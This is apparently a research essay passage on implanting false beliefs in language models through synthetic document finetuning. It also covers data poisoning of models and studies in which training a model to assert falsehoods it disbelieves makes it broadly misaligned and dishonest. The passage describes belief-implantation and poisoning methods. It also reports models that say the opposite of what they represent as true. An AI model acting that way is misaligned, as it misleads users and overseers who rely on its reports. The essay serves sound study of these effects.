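| Has a low falsity readout, with no other evidence | Very little | Belief, unfamiliarity or disbelief that the lens misses |
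| Denies the claim, doesn't use it, and has a high falsity readout | Denial by inference or known-false | Whether the model has stored anything about this claim |
| Does all of that, and can also name the claim and its source without a hint | Probably known-false | Whether it has stored that the claim is false or works this out each time |

The last row is the hardest to settle by questioning the model. A model might store the facts that a leaflet gives 450°F and that cakes bake at 350°F, then infer, each time someone asks, that the leaflet is wrong. It would pass every behavioural check without having stored the fact that the claim is false.

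### A causal test for a known-false state

Researchers could rule out this kind of inference by using claims for which the model has no true answer. They could invent 200 cakes and write documents in which a leaflet gives a baking temperature for each. The documents would say that half of the leaflets are right and half are wrong, but never give the correct temperature for the wrong ones. A second copy of the model would train on the same documents, except that the leaflets called right and wrong would be swapped. Højmark and colleagues used a similar design. The second copy matters because documents can change behaviour just by drawing attention to a topic. Both sets of documents in their study made an early o3 checkpoint break its promise less often than before.

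Suppose that the documents call the leaflet's figure of 450°F for one invented cake wrong. Let $R(t)$ be how often the model rejects temperature $t$ for that cake, and compute

$$S = R(450) - R(425).$$

A model that can deny claims only by inference should reject 450°F about as often as 425°F, making $S$ close to zero. If a model rejects 450°F 90% of the time and 425°F 20% of the time, $S$ is 70 percentage points, and the model must have stored something about the leaflet's figure.

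To find out what the model has stored, researchers would average, over most of the cakes, the difference in activations between the copy that learned the leaflet was wrong and the copy that learned it was right. They would then remove this direction from the model's activations when it answers questions about the remaining cakes. If the direction carries the status "false", $S$ should fall towards zero, but the model should still correctly state the leaflet's temperature. If it can no longer do so, the intervention has damaged the memory of the claim rather than its status. Removing a random direction of the same size should have little effect.

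This direction might just be the ordinary truth direction. To check, researchers could fit a truth direction to unrelated affirmative and negated statements, then subtract the part of this direction that lies along it. If removing the remainder still makes the model stop rejecting 450°F, that would be evidence for a separate known-false state. If removing the remainder has no effect, the model may simply store the leaflet's claim with a low truth score.

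Finally, they could add the direction when the model processes a figure it learned was right. The model should start to reject the figure and stop using it when it writes code for an oven. If it says the leaflet is wrong but still puts the leaflet's temperature in the code, the direction affects what the model says about the claim but not whether the model relies on it.

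## Side effects on other beliefs and on behaviour

Training a model on documents that say to bake cakes at 450°F can change more than its beliefs about baking. The tests of belief depth would mostly miss such changes because they cover only the implanted claim and its consequences.

### Bringing the claim up unprompted

One false claim Slocum and colleagues implanted was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had strong trial results and won unanimous approval. The approval was controversial, and the drug later came off the market. In one of their examples, a user asks what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy, and the model brings up Relyvrio. In another, a user wants help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, and the model invents a doctor who is reading the Relyvrio results.

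Slocum and colleagues call this salience, meaning how readily a topic comes up. To separate it from belief, they told models that their recent fine-tuning had included some false information and asked what it might be. They asked the same question about true information. The models named the implanted topic at similar rates either way.

If a model had stored the cake claim as a falsehood, it should name cakes more often when asked for something false it was taught than when asked for something true. If it names them in 40% of answers to the first question and 38% of answers to the second, only the two-point difference could reflect the claim's status, and the rest is due to the topic's salience. So a model that answers "something about cake temperatures" when asked what false thing it was taught has not necessarily recognised the claim as false. Equal rates aren't evidence of belief either,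 since Slocum and colleagues counted any specific mention of the topic.

Asking models whether they had any surprising beliefs was also an effective way to find the implanted topic, probably because the synthetic documents often expressed surprise.

#### Traces in unrelated text

Salience also shows up in a model's activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran models before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens they computed the average difference

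$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{after}} - h_j^{\text{before}}\right),$$

where $h_j$ is the middle-layer activation at token $j$. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, 20 of which had learned false claims through SDF.

The cake documents appear to change more than how a model processes questions about cakes, because these averages should otherwise contain little about baking. When Minder and colleagues decoded the differences into words, 20 to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model. They also added the difference to a cake model's activations while asking it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it produced a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

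They suspected overfitting. When every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by favouring text about cakes in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. The loss went up on the synthetic documents. On ordinary web text, it went down in the Qwen and Llama models, and the result for Gemma was unclear. This explanation doesn't depend on whether the documents are true, so a model trained on 40,000 accurate documents about cakes should have much the same problem.

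#### Reducing salience, or increasing it

Slocum and colleagues' standard method uses a masked prefix and ordinary web pages, which almost eliminated the models' ability to name the implanted topic. Penalising changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text helped less, and only when the penalty was very large. Using fewer synthetic documents reduced both the topic's salience and the models' belief.

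Minder and colleagues found that adding one web page for every ten synthetic documents removed much of the trace from the activations. It also noticeably weakened the smallest Llama model's belief in the false claims. Weaker belief would be a serious drawback for someone implanting a claim, but it might not matter to someone teaching a model that the claim is false, as long as the model could still recall the claim when asked.

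In *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer describe the opposite problem, where models recalled an implanted fact when questioned but didn't use it in tasks. They got better results by making the documents resemble the test. For a coding test, for example, the documents could discuss the fact alongside similar code. Putting the test prompts in front of the documents worked best, but it made some models write like web pages instead of assistants.

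This makes it harder to check whether a model keeps a claim out of related tasks. A model that writes 350 into the smart oven's code may have rejected 450°F or may never have considered it. One way to tell would be to mention the leaflet in the coding request without saying whether it is right. A model that represents the claim as false should still write 350.

### Telling real things from invented ones

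SDF documents describe false things in the same confident tone as true ones. Sutradhar and Roger checked whether this damages a model's general sense of what exists, using a test that they credit to Nutter and colleagues. They gave the model text such as "Is the Ondari River real or fictional? It is" and computed

$$p = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

from its predictions for the next word. There were 24 invented things, each paired with a real one of the same type. The Ondari River, for example, was paired with the Irrawaddy. Another 24 pairs matched famous fiction with reality, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. Separation is the average $p$ for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart.

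| Comparison | Model | $p$, real things | $p$, fictional things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Invented | SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Invented | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |
| Famous fiction | Original Qwen3-8B | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Famous fiction | SDF on one fact (average of 25 models) | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
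| Famous fiction | Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |

Separation on invented things fell from 0.938 to 0.620 after training on a single false fact. The models became more likely to accept unfamiliar rivers as real, but they did not start to doubt real ones. On average, they still judged the unfamiliar rivers more likely to be fictional than real.

SDF weakened the model's rejection of famous fictional names much less. The original model presumably rejects the Ondari River because the name is unfamiliar, whereas it has read many texts that treat Hogwarts as fictional. Stored knowledge that a name is fictional may survive SDF better than a general tendency to doubt unfamiliar names. If the same is true of false claims, a model that has stored 450°F as a known mistake should be better protected than one that only treats the figure as unusual. But the two sets of names also differ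 in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

It isn't clear that the damage came from the documents being false. SDF on accurate documents about obscure real things would be a useful control, because it might also teach a model that unfamiliar names are usually real. The number of false facts can't explain the damage, because the prompt-conditioned model trained on many more of them and did better. Its training put each fact in the prompt and included ordinary conversations, and either could have helped. Standard tests of knowledge and reasoning would not have revealed the problem, since all the models scored about the same as the original on three of them.

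### Spread to nearby beliefs

An experiment from January 2026 used probes to look for wider changes in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, after training on documents about three very implausible claims. The probes scored 40 simple statements, such as "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", from 0 for false to 1 for true. In the larger model, true statements scored an average of 0.88 higher than false ones before the training and between 0.67 and 0.78 higher afterwards.

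Training on mathematical reasoning reduced the gap to 0.75, while training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left it almost unchanged. A large shift in the kind of text may therefore be enough to make the probe distinguish true from false less clearly, even without false documents.

The same experiment tested 20 statements per claim that should be more likely if the claim were true. After the cake training, the smaller model's scores rose by 0.53 for the claim and 0.27 for the related statements. In the larger model, the claim's score rose by 0.38, while scores for the related statements fell by 0.02. The effect clearly spread to related statements in the larger model for only one of the three claims. Scores for unrelated statements were also more stable in the larger model than in the smaller one.

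With so few statements and only two model sizes, this is weak evidence that larger models are better at keeping an implanted claim from affecting their other beliefs. That separation is a defect when the aim is to edit the model's knowledge, but not when the model is only meant to know about a false claim.

### Repeated exposure to false statements

Developers often continue a model's pre-training on newly collected text, which will contain some errors. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, imitated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They chose 52 facts, gave each a plausible wrong answer (a "ball" instead of a "puck" for ice hockey), and wrote both versions into news stories, forum posts and other kinds of text. They then varied the share of false versions in the training data. To measure the model's preference, they used

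$$\Delta LL = \log p(\text{true answer} \mid x) - \log p(\text{false answer} \mid x),$$

which is negative when the model prefers the false answer to question $x$.

| Share of false versions | Responses favouring the false answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, and about 64% at most |

The share of ambiguous responses stayed at roughly 25 to 35%, so the models mostly replaced true answers with false ones instead of becoming unsure. They tended to change abruptly after a long period of stability. Some of this abruptness may come from counting only which answer the model prefers. If $\Delta LL$ falls steadily from 3 to −3, the preferred answer still changes all at once when $\Delta LL$ crosses zero.

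For some questions, the middle layers still favoured the true answer and only the late layers reversed it. For example, when asked for the fastest animal, one model favoured "cheetah" until layer 26 and then switched to "tiger". Churina and colleagues could also restore the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases by copying activations from a clean model into the poisoned one. This is weaker evidence of what the poisoned model retained, because the copying worked best near the last layers, where the clean model's answer is already almost fixed.

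Several of Churina and colleagues' results suggest that the poisoning harmed the models' overall performance, although the paper describes it as intact. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell severely, and by much more than after training on the true versions. Early in training, the models could write fluent justifications for a false answer, such as "helium has 4 protons", but after about 1,000 steps the justifications broke down into repetition. The false answers also carried over imperfectly to Russian, where the models more often gave unclear answers. Some of the apparent change in belief may be a habit of producing certain English words, in a model that heavy training has damaged.

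The training data consisted entirely of statements about these 52 facts, so "10%" means that a tenth of the statements about them were false, not a tenth of an ordinary web crawl. The low rate at 10% is therefore somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that a model retains a fact when its training data states the true version nine times as often as the false one. None of the false versions carried a disclaimer, so the experiment can't show whether labelling them would have helped.

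### Training a model to say what it doesn't believe

Earlier work on emergent misalignment mostly used harmful training data, such as dangerous medical advice. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmless falsehoods could have the same effect if a model disbelieved them. They had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the answer at the lowest level is Madrid, the one at the middle level is London, and the one at the highest level is that the tower is "floating in the Gulf of Mexico".

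They removed the instruction to answer wrongly and fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.6-27B on each level. They then asked the models two sets of unrelated open-ended questions, one from Betley and colleagues' original work on emergent misalignment and the other from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% at the lowest level to over 60% at the highest. The more the original model disbelieved the training answers, the more misaligned the trained model became, with correlations above 0.8 in every domain on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 4 31B showed the same relationship. The models lost little general knowledge, so the misaligned answers weren't just a result of general damage to the models.

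However, the answers at each level differ in more than how strongly a model disbelieves them. For one maths problem, the correct answer is 108, and the sample answers at the lowest, middle and highest levels are 110, 324 and 240. The highest-level answer is closer to 108 than the middle one, but its working is based on a misreading of the question and then contradicts itself. A model trained on such answers might learn to write nonsense confidently, which could affect its answers on other topics regardless of what it believes about the sums.

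#### One fact at a time

The second experiment is closer to an ordinary update, because it changes a single fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues began with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the original model clearly believed. For each they wrote 120 questions that don't presuppose either version. One question about Brexit asks whether a phone plan with EU roaming works on a trip from London to Paris. They then generated false answers in two ways:

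- For the instructed version, a prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, on the basis of the false claim that Britain had voted to remain, and never to admit that the claim was false.
- For the immersive version, the prompt described a world in which Britain had voted to remain, with the consequences that followed, and told the model that it knew this to be true.

The researchers removed both prompts before fine-tuning. The two datasets therefore contained similar questions and assertions of the same falsehood, and differed only in their answers.

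To measure what Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call surviving belief in the truth, they applied a truth probe after training and computed

$$B = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average probe score for statements of the true or the false version and $\sigma$ is the spread of scores on unrelated prompts. If statements that Britain left score 1.2 on average, statements that it stayed score 0.2, and $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $B = 2$. A negative value means that the false version now scores higher.

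All the models trained on instructed answers asserted the falsehood, but they differed widely in how misaligned they became. Those that most strongly represented the true version behaved worst. The correlation between $B$ and misaligned answers was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions.

The exception was a fact about Pluto, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues later repeat the figure of 0.96 and say that it excludes Pluto, so the first figure probably does too. The weaker correlation of 0.77 is imprecise because it is based on only 12 facts, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.93.

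The immersive answers caused less misalignment than the instructed ones for all 12 facts on the Betley questions and for 11 on the AISI questions, where the two tied on a fact about mitochondria. The difference was large for some facts and close to zero for others. Most of the immersive models had a negative $B$, meaning they had come to represent the false version as true. But they were still less misaligned than instructed models with the same level of surviving belief, so surviving belief can't explain the whole difference.

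#### Three measures that disagree

In the experiment with graded answers, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief in three ways:

| Measure | After training on very wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Open answers to new questions | About as wrong as the training answers |
| Probabilities in a multiple-choice question | Still favour the true answer |
| Truth probe | Separates true answers from wrong ones less well |

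They call this disagreement internal inconsistency, and suggest that it produces the misalignment. At the least, it shows that a model's statements, the options it selects and a probe's readings can disagree. A model can learn to say 450°F without losing the information it needs to choose 350°F from a list. The gravity model and many edited models behaved similarly.

It is harder to say which measure, if any, shows what the model believes. Training used only open questions, so the wrong answers may not have carried over to multiple choice. In that case, narrow training would explain the multiple-choice result without supposing a hidden belief that conflicts with the model's wrong answers.

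The probe's relationship to misalignment also seems to reverse between the two experiments. With graded answers, the models that became most misaligned were those in which the probe separated true from wrong answers least, whereas with single facts they were those in which it separated them most. The patterns match, as Villegas-Suarez and colleagues say they do, only if belief is measured by multiple-choice probabilities in the first experiment and by the probe in the second. Perhaps thousands of wrong answers across a whole subject change what the probe responds to, while one wrong fact doesn't. Reporting both measures for both experiments would help settle this.

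#### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Models that keep a true belief after being trained to deny it could also tend to be misaligned, without the belief causing the misalignment. Training a model to state a falsehood can change either what it believes or whether it says what it believes. Suppose the log-odds of giving the true answer are $hm$, where $m$ is how strongly the model represents that answer as true and $h$ is how honestly it reports what it represents, with a negative $h$ meaning that it says the opposite. Training on the false answer pushes $hm$ below zero, so either $m$ or $h$ must change sign.

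With small training steps, each factor changes in proportion to the other, so $m^2 - h^2$ stays constant. If the model starts with a strong belief, say $m = 4$ and $h = 1$, the constant is 15. Then $m$ can't fall below $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$, so $h$ changes sign, and the model still represents the truth but says the opposite. If it starts with a weak belief, say $m = 0.5$ and $h = 1$, then $h$ can't fall below about 0.87, so $m$ changes sign, and the model honestly reports a new false belief.

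If $h$ also governs other topics, the first model will be dishonest in general. Facts with more surviving belief would then also show more misalignment, even though neither causes the other, because both depend on how firmly the model initially believed the truth. Real models don't have a single number for honesty, but the measurements after training fit this explanation fairly well. Activations shifted most along directions associated with dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulative scheming.

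The comparison of instructed and immersive answers is better causal evidence because it holds the fact and the starting belief fixed. But the model that wrote the instructed answers had just been told to answer incorrectly, and it could have left traces of that instruction in the text, which might affect the comparison. Such traces can be very hard to see. For example, one of the models that Minder and colleagues studied had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers.

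Villegas-Suarez and colleagues looked for differences between the two datasets. A safety filter and a model asked to judge harm each flagged at most about 2% of either dataset. A classifier that only counts words could tell the datasets apart with 89% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it hadn't seen, so it was mostly picking up wording specific to each fact. They also report that directions for personality traits cannot distinguish the datasets. But in their detailed results, the instructed answers scored higher on sycophancy for all seven facts they examined. They point out that a prompt telling the model to assert a claim without qualification might be enough to cause this.

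A cleaner test would use identical answers and vary only what the model believes beforehand. Researchers could use SDF to implant the 450°F claim in one copy of a model and an unrelated false claim in another, then train both copies on the same answers recommending 450°F. If asserting a disbelieved claim causes misalignment, the copy that already believes the 450°F claim should end up less misaligned. If the two are equally misaligned, something in the answers is causing the misalignment.

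Until someone runs such a test, it would be sensible not to train a model to assert a claim it is supposed to know is false. The instructed version resembles the "pretend" conversations that stopped Slocum and colleagues' models from believing implanted claims, except that Slocum and colleagues kept the instruction to pretend in the training data. Keeping the instruction there might also prevent this kind of misalignment, since similar prompts have worked with harmful data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not try this. They also tested only fine-tuning on questions and answers, so it is unknown whether SDF on labelled falsehoods has the same effect.
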